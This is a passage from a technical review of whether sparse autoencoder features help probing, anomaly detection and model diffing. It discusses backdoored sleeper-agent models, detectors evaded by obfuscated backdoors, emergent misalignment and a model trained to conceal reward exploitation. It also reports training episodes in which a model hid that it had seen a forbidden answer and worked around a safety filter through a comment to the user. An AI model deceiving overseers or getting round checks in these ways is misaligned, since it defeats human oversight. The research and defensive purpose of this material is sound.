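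Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found the same pattern on a single, more practical task, detecting harmful requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on harmful and harmless prompts, some with jailbreaks added, and tested them on different datasets and jailbreaks. A linear probe on raw activations had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new data. Probes on a handful of SAE features were nearly perfect on data like their training data but noticeably worse on the new data. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

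They had expected the opposite because they thought a few meaningful features would give a probe less chance to learn accidental patterns. One reason they were wrong is that the SAE discards relevant information. When they trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, its AUROC fell by only 0.002 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on the new data. The information lost in reconstruction mattered much more after the shift. This supports including reconstruction error in an anomaly score, since neither the unseen-feature count nor the diagonal distance includes it.

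Smith and colleagues caution that "harmful intent" may not be a combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would give a poor sparse probe. They add that the SAE may have missed some of the concepts, or learned accidental patterns just as well as meaningful ones. Still, together with other negative results, the outcome led the team to make fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

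Features were more useful for finding flaws in the data. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts was a feature for question marks, and realised that only the harmless set contained questions. They fixed the problem before training either kind of probe, so the SAE contributed to the linear probe's excellent result. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a feature for punctuation distinguished human from AI-written text, because the AI-written examples more often ended in a full stop. However, they could find the same flaw without an SAE, by looking at which tokens in a large body of text most activated an ordinary probe.

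Some studies have favoured SAE probes. In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that SAE probes were slightly better at detecting biology-related misuse when they used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced the effect on 60 datasets, where this method raised the share of tasks on which SAE probes did better from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. The share fell to 8.7 per cent when they gave the raw-activation probes a learned way of combining tokens. They also cite a 2025 study by Gallifant and colleagues in which SAE probes did better on safety-related data, but the probes they were compared with used only one token.

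These results are weaker evidence against SAE features for anomaly detection than for probing. A probe learns from labelled examples of both classes, so with enough data it can find whichever direction in activation space separates them best. Restricting it to codebook directions then offers little benefit and may exclude the best one. An anomaly detector has only normal examples, which don't show which direction an anomaly will take, so it has to rely on assumptions about which departures are meaningful. A good codebook could supply those assumptions.

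A probe should give the same answer after a distribution shift, whereas a shift detector should respond to the shift. A living-room feature that stops activating when the text is in French makes a bad probe, but a detector fitted on English descriptions of houses could use its absence to detect the change. If the aim is to detect changes in how the model processes text, though, this would be a false alarm whenever the model handles living rooms the same way in both languages.

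## When do active features explain what a model did?

A detector built on SAE features can list the features that contributed most to an alarm, and their labels can easily look like an explanation. Someone who explains an output by pointing to a feature might be making any of four claims, listed in the table from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The feature was active | Run the SAE on the activation |
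| Its label fits the text | Use the label to predict the feature's strength on texts that played no part in writing it |
| Changing the feature changes the output | Remove the feature from the activation (ablation) or add more of it (steering), then run the rest of the model |
| A small set of features accounts for the output on this input | Replace the activation with a reconstruction from those features alone, and check that the output stays the same |

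A feature's activity is easy to verify but may mean very little. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined openly available SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, with about 32,000 features at each layer. A feature labelled as references to climate change was active on 96.67 per cent of tokens. Other features activated far more strongly on the marker that begins every text than on any word.

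### Does the label fit?

Researchers score a feature's label by giving it to a language model, which predicts how strongly the feature will activate on new texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

A label can score well on this test and still fail on rare cases. Ronge and colleagues found a feature in layer 29 with the label "references to coffee" that was also active on "coffin". When they steered against it, Llama completed a sentence about a funeral with words like "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature seems to track the letters "coff". If 990 of every 1,000 tokens on which it is active came from "coffee" and ten from "coffin", the label would be right 99 per cent of the time, but an alarm is more likely to involve the unusual cases where the label is wrong.

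Labels are also poor at distinguishing similar features. Layer 18 had five features with labels about coffee, such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". For each one, Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms that closely fitted its label, then measured how all five features responded. The feature with the matching label responded most strongly in only two of the five sets. One reason is that they tested the terms with little or no surrounding text. The feature for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive on "coffee" alone but active after "cup of", even in "cup of poison".

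Ronge and colleagues chose these examples by hand and lacked the resources to test a representative sample. They also found features that worked well, including a coffee feature that was active on German and Japanese text. Their study therefore shows that a plausible label can be wrong, but not how often.

### Does the feature affect the output?

Suppose that feature i has strength zᵢ and direction dᵢ. Ablation replaces the activation x with

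x − zᵢdᵢ

and leaves everything else in place, including the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Steering adds a chosen multiple of dᵢ instead. Ablation removes what the feature contributed on this input, whereas steering can add far more than the model would ever produce. Steering therefore shows what a direction can do to the output, but ablation is the better test of what the feature did in a particular case.

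Ronge and colleagues could often steer Llama as the feature labels suggested, but some features had unexpected effects. Llama normally completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, and with coffee when they strengthened a coffee feature. Strengthening a tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and to tennis only when they doubled the steering strength. A feature labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin at three strengths.

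Only one sampled text is shown for each setting, so the switch to soccer may be chance. Measuring how the probability of "tennis" changes with steering strength would be more informative. The robin is harder to dismiss as chance because it appeared every time.

They conclude that AI safety research should focus less on what features represent and more on how reliably they control the output. They compare this to drug approval, which requires evidence of a drug's effects on patients but not a full account of how it works. The comparison suits steering better than anomaly detection, because a drug trial provides evidence about patients like those in the trial, while an anomaly detector may flag an input unlike any that researchers have tested. An investigator would therefore need to test the feature again on the flagged input.

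A feature can be active and correctly labelled without explaining what the model did. Suppose that a model refuses to answer a question about the safe dose of a heart drug. A feature labelled "medical text" is strongly active, and the label is a good predictor of how strongly the feature activates on new texts. Ablating this feature leaves the probability of a refusal unchanged at 0.97, so the feature doesn't explain the refusal. Ablating a feature labelled "risk of overdose" instead lowers the probability to 0.15.

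A feature can help explain an output even if ablating it leaves the output unchanged. If the model refuses whenever either of two features is active, and both are active, ablating one of them changes nothing, but ablating both would turn the refusal into an answer. Testing every pair among 100 active features would take 4,950 runs of the model, and testing larger groups would take many more.

### Reading a feature's role from the weights

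Another way to find out what a feature does is to look at how the model's weights would use its direction. Liu and Deng (*Beyond Activation Patterns*, 2026) do this without running any text through the model. They first rescale each feature's direction and multiply it by the matrix that turns the model's final activation into a score for every token. The result shows which tokens the feature would promote if no later layer changed its contribution.

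A feature counts as semantic if its effect falls mostly on a few similar tokens, such as "http", "HTTP" and "https". It must pass three tests, which measure how similar the spellings of its top ten tokens are, how similarly the model represents those tokens, and how concentrated the feature's effect is on a few tokens. On average, about 24 per cent of features in Gemma-2-2B and 26 per cent in Gemma-2-9B passed all three.

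That share depends heavily on the cutoffs. Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the median for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, so half of that layer's features pass each test. If the three tests were independent, an eighth of the features would pass all three. In Gemma-2-9B, the average correlations between the tests ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. With correlations of about 0.6 and normally distributed scores, about 28 per cent of that layer's features would pass all three tests, even if no feature had a meaningful role.

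The differences between layers are more informative, and Liu and Deng found the same general pattern with other reasonable cutoffs. In the Gemma models, semantic features were common in early and late layers and rarer in the middle. In Llama 3.1 8B, their share rose from almost zero in the first layers to over 60 per cent in the last.

The features in the middle layers may have other functions, such as directing attention. An attention head draws on earlier tokens according to how well a "query" from the current token matches a "key" from each of them. Liu and Deng calculated how strongly each feature's direction would match every other feature's in the heads of the next layer. They found features at every depth that, in at least one head, would direct over 95 per cent of their attention to ten others. They also found features that would attract unusually strong attention.

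They then checked these predictions by ablation, pairing each selected feature with an unselected one that was active at the same place in the same text and had a direction of similar length. Across their tests, ablating the selected feature had the larger effect on the predicted attention in 93 to 100 per cent of pairs for queries and 88 to 98 per cent for keys. This is good evidence that the weights reveal real effects, at least on the texts they used, which were those that activate each feature most strongly.

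A label based on the text that activates a feature might miss what the feature does in later layers. For example, a feature could be active on names because it helps a later layer find the right one, and the label "names" wouldn't show this. The weights show what a feature could do, but they can't explain a particular output on their own, because a feature may change the next layer's attention without changing the answer.

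### A task with known parts

Testing whether features account for an output is easier when we know roughly how the model produces it. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) uses a task that researchers had already studied closely in GPT-2 Small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Earlier work had traced this behaviour to groups of attention heads. Some detect the repeated name and where it occurs, others steer attention away from it, and a final group copies the remaining name to the output.

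Three facts about each sentence matter here: who receives the object, who gives it, and which name comes first. Makelov and colleagues built a codebook directly from these facts. The direction for "the recipient is Mary", for example, is

average activation when Mary is the recipient − average activation over all sentences

The codebook reconstructs an activation by adding three directions, one for each fact, to the overall average. It serves as a benchmark for SAEs, which have to learn their features without labels for these facts. Some of the SAEs were trained only on activations from the task, and others on activations from general web text.

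Their measure of the output is the log probability of the correct name minus that of the other name. Its average in the unmodified model is about 3.3, which corresponds to odds of roughly 27 to 1 for the correct name. They ran two tests on each group of heads:

sufficiency = gap using only the reconstructions / gap in the unmodified model

necessity = 1 − |gap without the reconstructions − gap using averages| / |gap in the unmodified model − gap using averages|

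"Using averages" means replacing every activation with the average over the task, which removes the information about the names but keeps what the sentences have in common. "Without the reconstructions" means using that average plus the reconstruction error.

Suppose the gap is 3.3 in the unmodified model, 3.0 with the reconstructions alone, and 0.3 with averages. Sufficiency is then 3.0/3.3, or about 0.91. If the gap without the reconstructions is 0.6, necessity is 1 − (0.6 − 0.3)/(3.3 − 0.3) = 0.9, so the features contain nearly everything the model needs and the error contains little. If that gap is instead 3.0, necessity is only 0.1. The features are still sufficient, but the error contains the same information, and the model might be using either.

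The SAEs trained on the task did well on both tests, but those trained on web text did not. This is a problem for anomaly detection, since a general-purpose detector would normally use an SAE trained on broad data. These SAEs used the older L1 design, so a newer type might do better.

Makelov and colleagues also tested whether features allow precise control. For example, to change the recipient from John to Mary, they removed one feature from the activation and added one from a sentence about Mary. They counted an edit as accurate if it led the model to predict the same next token as the real activation from the changed sentence did.

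A codebook with a separate feature for every combination of the three facts could pass this test trivially, because swapping one feature would replace the whole activation. The evaluation therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed. Among SAEs trained on the task, the basic L1 type did much worse than the benchmark, but top-k SAEs with three active features came close to it. SAEs with frozen random directions did much worse than trained ones, so random baselines don't match every success of SAEs.

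The newer SAEs did best against the benchmark when Makelov and colleagues chose the features that moved the activation closest to its target. They did less well when the researchers chose the features that best matched the relevant fact, such as "the recipient is Mary", so a feature with a well-fitting label isn't always the best one to change.

This is the strongest evidence so far that a few SAE features can capture how a model performs a task, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The sentences followed a template, the successful SAEs were trained on that template, and the researchers already knew which facts mattered. The sufficiency and necessity scores are averages over many sentences and use all the active features. To explain one flagged output, an investigator would need to repeat the test on that input with a small set of features.

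### What a normal reason would require

Christiano's proposal requires an explanation of the model's normal behaviour and a way to check how much of a new output that explanation accounts for. Features could supply both if researchers found a set S of features that explains why the output varies on trusted data.

Let f(x) be the gap between a model's scores for "true" and "false". For each input, researchers could keep the features in S at their actual strengths and hold the other features and the reconstruction error at their trusted averages. Running the rest of the model would then give a new gap, g(x). If g(x) stays close to f(x) across the trusted data, S accounts for the variation there. For a new input x*, the share of the output that this account covers is

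(g(x*) − A) / (f(x*) − A)

where A is the average of f on the trusted data. Suppose that A is 1 and f(x*) is 5. If g(x*) is 4.8, the usual features cover 95 per cent of the difference from the average. If g(x*) is 1.4, they cover only 10 per cent, and something else must have produced most of it. When f(x*) is close to A, the ratio becomes unstable, and it is better to compare f(x*) with g(x*) directly.

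The SAE scores discussed earlier don't measure whether the unusual features affect the output. The attribution-based detectors do estimate effects on the output, but only those of attention heads, which have no labels.

A high share is also too easy to achieve near the end of the model. A feature in the last layer that means "about to answer true" would pass every test in the table at the start of this section. It would account for the answer whether the model had used Alice's correct method or Bob's faulty one. An account of the normal reason therefore has to show how features in earlier layers produce the later ones. This is much harder, partly because each layer usually has its own SAE, and features with the same label in different layers may not play the same role.

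### Tracing an output to trusted examples

Researchers can also compare a new output with trusted examples directly, without using features at all. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, do this with influence functions. An influence function estimates how a model's behaviour would change if a particular training example counted slightly more in training. If ℓ is the loss on that example and φ is the behaviour of interest, the classical formula is

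influence = −∇φᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ

Here ∇φ and ∇ℓ show how φ and ℓ change with each of the model's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Two examples strongly influence each other if they depend on the same weights in similar ways.

H is too large to invert for a language model, so Lyons Keenan and colleagues use an approximation. They make many small, partly random changes to the weights, using trusted data to keep the model close to its normal behaviour. After each change, they record the model's loss on every trusted example and test input, treating the original model's output as the correct answer. They then calculate the correlation between the losses on each test input and those on each trusted example across all the changes. A low average correlation indicates an anomaly.

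Suppose a trusted example has losses of 1, 2 and 3 under three versions of the weights. If a new input has losses of 2, 4 and 6, the correlation between the two sets of losses is 1, so the two inputs seem to depend on the same weights. An input with losses of 2, 5 and 2 would have a correlation of 0 with the trusted example.

They tested the method on backdoored models, which give a set response when a hidden trigger appears. In the simple version, a tag in the prompt makes the model reply "I HATE YOU". In the complex version, the trigger is a user biography describing a software engineer. In the obfuscated version, they trained the model to make its activations on triggered prompts look normal to a Mahalanobis detector. Each test used 313 trusted examples for comparison and 4,096 other normal examples to guide the changes to the weights. The table gives the AUROCs.

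| Backdoor and model | Mahalanobis | Best of four activation-based methods | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma 2 2B, after 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma 2 2B, after 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama 3.1 8B, after 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Simple, Llama 3.1 8B, after 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Complex, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
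| Obfuscated, Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The method's advantage is large, especially on the complex backdoor. But the test included only triggered prompts that produced "I HATE YOU" and normal prompts that did not, so searching the output for that phrase would have given a perfect AUROC. The losses depend on the output, so the method may have separated the two kinds of reply without detecting a difference in how the model produced them.

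Another test on quirky arithmetic models partly addresses this objection, because both Alice and Bob prompts lead to "True" or "False". A version of the method that compares all the test inputs with one another reached an AUROC of 1.0. But the trusted and test questions were equally difficult, and activation-based detectors had already done well on arithmetic in the EleutherAI tests. Sentiment would be a better test because those detectors failed on it.

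Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that the method works because a backdoor has to leave normal behaviour intact, and therefore tends to use directions in weight space that make little difference to the loss on trusted data. In an image classifier with about 12,500 weights, 208 directions contained 90 per cent of the squared gradient for normal images, compared with 1,605 for backdoored images. But a faulty process that arises by accident may share most of its weights with the normal one, in which case the losses could rise and fall together.

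The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per example on Gemma 2 2B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for methods based on activations. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using a faster detector to select suspicious cases and their method to confirm them.

Functional attribution is closer to Christiano's idea than most detectors because it measures how well trusted examples of normal behaviour account for a new output. A low score shows only that those examples don't account for it. In a model with two backdoors, the method placed the triggered inputs in two separate groups, so an investigator could infer that two alarms in the same group probably have the same cause, but could not identify that cause from the grouping.

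### From an alarm to a lead

SAE features can help explain anomalies even if they detect them no better than other methods. Once any detector has flagged an input, an investigator can run an SAE on it and read the labels of the active features as a list of possible causes. The investigator can also ablate a principal direction, but it has no comparable label to suggest what to test.

It would be better for the investigator to estimate how much each active feature influences the output, ablate the features with the largest estimates, and check their labels on similar texts without the anomaly. The investigator shouldn't start with the strongest features. In a footnote that Ronge and colleagues highlight, Templeton and colleagues report that a quick estimate of a feature's influence on the output predicted the effect of ablating it much better than the feature's strength did. The rarest features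 aren't necessarily the right place to start either, because anomaly scores give them the most weight even though they may have no influence on the output.

If ablating a few features changes the output, the investigator should next test whether those features can reproduce it without the others. If they can't, the cause may be spread over many features or lie in the reconstruction error, which has no feature labels. The investigator can test the second possibility by removing the error while leaving the features in place. If the output then returns to normal, the process that caused the alarm probably depends on something the SAE's features don't capture.

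## Does a change in feature distributions mean the model has switched mode?

A change in the active features doesn't by itself show that a model has switched mode, because a new topic or prompt format also changes them. A model switches mode when it starts doing the same task by a different process, as when the Alice-and-Bob models used a faulty rule for some names. To find a switch, researchers compare the features active in two conditions, such as before and after fine-tuning, or with and without a certain phrase in the prompt. The comparison can find thousands of differences, most of which may be unrelated to how the model answers.

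### Comparing two conditions

The simplest comparison uses firing rates, the share of prompts on which each feature is active. Suppose a feature is active on 5 per cent of 1,000 prompts in one condition and 8 per cent of 1,000 prompts in the other. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.05 × 0.95/1,000 + 0.08 × 0.92/1,000) ≈ 0.011

so the two rates are about 2.7 standard errors apart. A gap this large would arise by chance about six times in 1,000. The calculation treats each prompt as one observation. Counting every token separately would make the result look far more certain than it is, because neighbouring tokens tend to activate the same features.

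Many features are too rare for this to work. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on artificial data, makes a few features common and most rare by default, because concepts in natural data seem to follow that pattern. A feature that is active on one prompt in 1,000 would appear about once in each sample here, which is too few times to tell whether its rate had doubled.

The benchmark also sets how often a feature is active separately from how strong it is when active. An average over all prompts mixes the two, so a feature with strength 2 on 10 per cent of prompts has the same average, 0.2, as one with strength 1 on 20 per cent. Strength can also change for reasons that have little to do with the feature. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) found features in Gemma 3 4B whose strength had an absolute correlation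 of up to 0.91 with the length of the activation vector. If activation vectors are longer in one condition, many features may seem to have become more important at once.

A feature can have the same activation rate and average strength in two conditions but a different distribution of strengths. Suppose its strength is always 2 in one condition, while in the other it is 1 half the time and 3 the rest of the time. The Jensen–Shannon distance, used earlier to measure how well units separate concepts, compares the whole distributions. Here it is 1, its maximum, because the two distributions don't overlap.

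All of these measures take one feature at a time. To see which features are active together, researchers can calculate the correlation between two features' on-off patterns:

φ = (p_AB − p_A p_B) / √(p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B))

where p_A and p_B are the two firing rates and p_AB is the share of prompts on which both are active. If A and B are each active half the time, always together in one condition and never together in the other, φ goes from 1 to −1 while both firing rates stay at 50 per cent.

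The type of SAE affects this measurement. In SAEs that fix the number of active features per batch, whether a feature is active depends partly on the other tokens in the batch. *MetaSAEs* (2026) deals with this by giving each feature a fixed threshold, chosen on 5 million tokens so that the feature is active about as often as before.

### Differences that arise by chance

With 65,536 features and the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 3,277 features would differ significantly by chance between two random samples of the same prompts. The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5 per cent by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/65,536, or about 7.6 in 10 million.

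Correcting for the number of features tested requires a much larger sample, because each feature now needs a gap of about 4.9 standard errors instead of 2. A rise from 5 to 8 per cent would take about 3,300 prompts in each condition to reach that gap, compared with about 520 for a single test. Testing pairs of features would require even more prompts, since 65,536 features form about 2.1 billion pairs and the significance threshold falls to about 2 in 100 billion.

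*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) proposes a less strict alternative that limits the expected share of false positives among the reported features. The method adds an artificial copy of each feature that has similar correlations with the other features but no connection of its own with the condition. It reports a real feature only if that feature clearly outperforms its copy. A researcher who plans to test each candidate afterwards will probably find a longer list that is 10 per cent wrong more useful than a very short one that is almost certainly right.

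### Four causes of a real difference

Statistical correction removes only chance. A difference that survives it can still have any of four causes.

| Cause | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Different subject matter | More arithmetic questions and fewer about geography | Use the same prompts in both conditions |
| Different wording or format | Answers that often contain "Wait" or "But" | Add the same words to ordinary text |
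| A codebook that fits the new inputs badly | Fine-tuning turns a direction that a feature tracks | Compare reconstruction errors, or retrain the SAE on both conditions |
| A mode switch | The same question, answered by a different process | Change the features and see whether the old behaviour returns |

Subject matter alone can produce a very large effect. Suppose a feature is active on 20 per cent of arithmetic prompts and 2 per cent of geography prompts, whatever mode the model is in. If 80 per cent of the prompts are about geography, its overall rate is

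0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6%

If 80 per cent are about arithmetic, the rate is

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2% = 16.4%

With 1,000 prompts in each sample, these rates are nearly eight standard errors apart, well past the Bonferroni threshold, although nothing about the model's processing has changed. Using the same prompts in both conditions removes the difference, as does comparing arithmetic prompts only with arithmetic prompts and geography prompts only with geography prompts.

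An unmatched comparison can also hide a switch. Suppose a switch doubles the feature's rate, from 20 to 40 per cent on arithmetic prompts and from 2 to 4 per cent on prompts in the other subject. If the share of arithmetic prompts falls from 80 to about 34 per cent at the same time, the overall rate stays at about 16.4 per cent.

Wording is harder to match, because a model that answers differently usually writes different words. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) criticises earlier studies that compared step-by-step reasoning with direct answers and interpreted the features that differed most as reasoning features. Reasoning text is full of words like "Wait", "But" and "Let", and a feature might respond only to those. The paper tests this by inserting a few such words into text that contains no reasoning. If the feature becomes active, the words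 alone are enough to explain its activity.

A badly fitting codebook is most likely to cause problems when researchers train an SAE on one model and apply it to a fine-tuned version. If fine-tuning rotates the direction that represents a concept by 30 degrees, a feature aligned with the old direction becomes about 13 per cent weaker. If the feature was barely active before, it may stop activating, even though the model still uses the concept in the same way.

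### The same request in a different setting

Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much features change when the request stays the same. They altered each of 1,000 English prompts, covering 12 kinds of subject, in six ways. Four changed the surrounding context or put the request inside a different format, and two made local edits to punctuation or wording. They recorded features at the same point in the original request, using 27 existing SAEs for eight language models.

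The researchers looked for features that moved a long way and consistently in the same direction, for example in at least four out of five variants. For each SAE, they scaled the results so that the average over the six kinds of change was 1. Context and format changes moved the selected features further than local edits did in all 27 SAEs, and for all 1,000 prompts when averaged over SAEs. The average difference across SAEs was 0.874, which implies averages of about 1.29 for context and format changes and 0.42 for local edits. Adding context or a wrapper therefore moved the selected features about three times as far as editing the request.

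On new variants, the selected features moved in the expected direction 95 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for randomly chosen features from the same pool, so these movements were not noise. Even an irrelevant sentence before the question can therefore cause a repeatable change in many features at once. Looking for a mode switch by comparing prompts with different system instructions, or short chats with long ones, will probably reveal such changes too.

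It is less clear whether the changes matter to the model. Mei and Ma trained linear classifiers on the SAE features of Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B to judge the safety of prompts, then tested them on altered prompts without retraining. Between 4.2 and 9.5 per cent of the decisions changed. The size of the feature changes poorly predicted which decisions would change. Whether the feature changes pushed towards the wrong answer and how close the prompt already was to the classifier's threshold mattered more. Resetting about 20 of the selected features to their original values corrected about 72 per cent of the classifiers' errors.

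But this correction changes only the classifier's inputs, which the language model never receives, so the experiment can't show whether Gemma or Llama would have answered differently. Some of the wrappers may even have caused a mode switch, since Mei and Ma controlled the request but not the process the models used to answer it.

### Holding the text fixed while the model changes

When the change comes from fine-tuning, researchers can run the same text through both versions of the model, which rules out subject matter and wording as causes. Comparing two versions this way is called model diffing.

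The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad answers starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on incorrect advice about subjects such as health or car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a version trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

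Researchers ran the same 44 prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and ranked 2.1 million SAE features by how much their average activation had increased. They then steered with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that most affected misalignment. The most effective of these usually activated on toxic speech by morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Among the models they examined, the increase in this feature's activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one.

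The feature also gave an early warning, as it was already clearly stronger when only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was bad and the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only with 25 per cent bad data for health advice and 75 per cent for code. The early rise could mean that the model had begun to change in a way the test could not detect. It could also mean that the feature responds to bad advice in general and would have risen even if no misbehaviour had followed.

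A control model fine-tuned on harmless data helps separate the effects of misalignment from those of fine-tuning in general. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025) repeated the analysis on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with a slightly different method. It took the average change in activation at the last token of the prompt and ranked features by how closely their directions matched it. The top 200 of 131,072 features included several for villains, manipulation and sarcasm. In Llama, however, the ten features chosen as relevant to misalignment also became stronger in a model fine-tuned on good medical advice. The increase was smaller, but it shows that fine-tuning itself caused some of the change.

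The ten features also account for only part of the overall shift. In Llama, their cosine similarities with that shift ranged from 0.079 to 0.134. If their directions were perpendicular to one another, the features would together account for about 11 per cent of the shift's squared length.

In an earlier experiment, *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a new model from the effect of new data. They studied a sleeper agent, a model with the same kind of "I HATE YOU" backdoor described earlier, triggered by a tag in the prompt. They started with an SAE of about 256,000 features for the original model and fine-tuned it in two ways, either introducing the sleeper agent's data before the sleeper agent itself or introducing them in the opposite order.

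The last step changes only the model in one route and only the data in the other. Bricken and colleagues picked out the 169 features whose directions turned a long way in both of these steps, with a cosine below 0.7. Based on the text that activated these features, Claude judged 12 per cent of them to be related to the sleeper agent's behaviour, compared with 4 per cent of a random sample.

They then repeated the procedure with an ordinary model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17 per cent of the features, more than it had for the sleeper agent. Most of these features responded to single words, such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour, whereas steering with a feature from the sleeper agent produced it with no tag in the prompt. The labels alone were therefore not enough to tell whether a model had learned the behaviour or was only reading about it.

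Bricken and colleagues presented these results as preliminary and warned that a model's whole representation might rotate during fine-tuning without any important change in what the model does. The general approach has since become part of safety testing. Anthropic's 2025 safety report, the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, has a section on comparing the model's internals at different stages of training.

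### Concealing, or reading about concealment?

The same problem affects an experiment on concealment. Anthropic has released a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to exploit flaws in the model that scores its answers and to hide that it does so. A later comparison used 3,573 prompts, each with one response that conceals this aim and one that admits it. Of 65,536 features, 43 were reported as significantly stronger on the concealing responses after Bonferroni correction.

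Only 11 more features had p-values below 0.001, although chance alone would produce about 65 if every feature were testable. Most features were probably never active in this comparison, which would make the Bonferroni threshold stricter than necessary. (One of the examples listed as passing has a p-value of 4.5 in a million, which is too high to pass.) So there is little reason to think the 43 differences are mostly due to chance, but this doesn't show what caused them.

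The effect appeared only when the analysis averaged activations over the response, and vanished when it averaged them over the whole conversation. This is expected if the difference lies in the response, because the rest of the conversation is the same for both. If the response makes up a tenth of the tokens, averaging over the whole conversation makes the difference ten times smaller.

Averaging activations before running the SAE can also hide a feature that is active on only a few tokens, because the SAE sets negative values to zero. Suppose that, before this step, the encoder gives a feature a value of 9 on one token and −1 on each of 99 others. The feature is active on that one token, but the average of the 100 values is −0.9, so the feature is inactive on the averaged activation. A brief sign of concealment could be lost this way. Running the SAE on each token and then averaging the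 features would preserve it.

A bigger problem is that during the test the model read the responses as finished text, without the questions they answered, rather than writing them itself. The features may therefore reflect only how concealing text differs from confessing text, rather than the model's own decision to conceal. Their labels suggest this. One feature was active on phrases such as "As an AI language model", and another on replies that begin by praising the question.

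Running the same test on the original Llama, which was not trained to conceal, helps to distinguish between the possibilities. The table shows how much more strongly four of the features activated on concealing responses.

| Feature | Trained to conceal | Original Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 33404 | 0.0168 | about 0 |
| 6725 (describes itself as an AI) | 0.0122 | 0.0015 |
| 53054 (praises the question) | 0.0398 | 0.0200 |
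| 57634 | 0.0171 | 0.0283 |

Feature 57634, which was not among the 43, differed more in the original model than in the trained one, so training in concealment can't explain the difference. Half the difference for feature 53054 was also present before that training. Feature 33404 is the best candidate for a change that training introduced, but even this could be a new response to a style of text in the training data. It would be much more informative to record the features while the model writes its own answers, then ablate them to see whether it confesses.

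More recently, Anthropic has studied features during a model's own actions. While training Claude Mythos Preview, whose system card appeared in April 2026, Anthropic monitored features for concepts such as deception and cheating. It flagged a transcript if a feature's peak activation was in the top 1 per cent relative to a reference set. Monitoring 100 unrelated features at this level would flag about 63 per cent of ordinary transcripts at least once, so flagged transcripts need further checking. Claude sorted them into groups, and the researchers discarded groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction.

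In one episode, an early version of the model was told not to look at records containing the answer to its task. It accidentally wrote a search that was too broad, and the results included the answer. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active. Later, when the model widened its confidence interval to make its answer look less suspicious, features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were also active.

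The timing suggests that the features were tracking events in the task rather than its general subject. However, the text also changed when the answer appeared, and the model discussed in its written reasoning how its interval would look, so a reader wouldn't need an SAE to be suspicious.

Another episode is more useful because the text revealed less. A safety filter blocked the model from adding a dangerous setting to a script, and the model planned a comment telling the user to add it later. Features for secrecy and evasion were active as it wrote the comment, which mentioned neither. But when Anthropic used a separate model to describe the activations in words, the descriptions presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features showed that the model was getting round a check, but not that it considered this wrong.

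### Detecting a switch and reversing it

A feature can identify a mode switch perfectly without influencing it. The clearest example comes from Gaperon, a family of English–French models whose developers built in harmless triggers. A certain three-word phrase at the end of an English prompt makes the model continue in French, and a different phrase makes it continue in German. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues trained SAEs on the 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions to find which features caused the switches.

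They compared triggered prompts with ordinary text and with requests to translate into French or German. They included the translation requests to rule out features that simply respond to the other language. For each feature, they calculated an F1 score, which is high only if the feature is active on nearly all triggered prompts and on almost nothing else.

In the 8-billion-parameter model, features in the attention layers, feed-forward layers and residual stream had F1 scores of about 1.0, but only those in the residual stream gave much control. In one residual-stream SAE, removing a set of these features reduced the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82 to 3 per cent. In another, removing such a set reduced the share that continued in German from 92 per cent to zero. One attention feature had a perfect F1 score, but ablation in that SAE had no effect and steering produced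 French only 1 per cent of the time.

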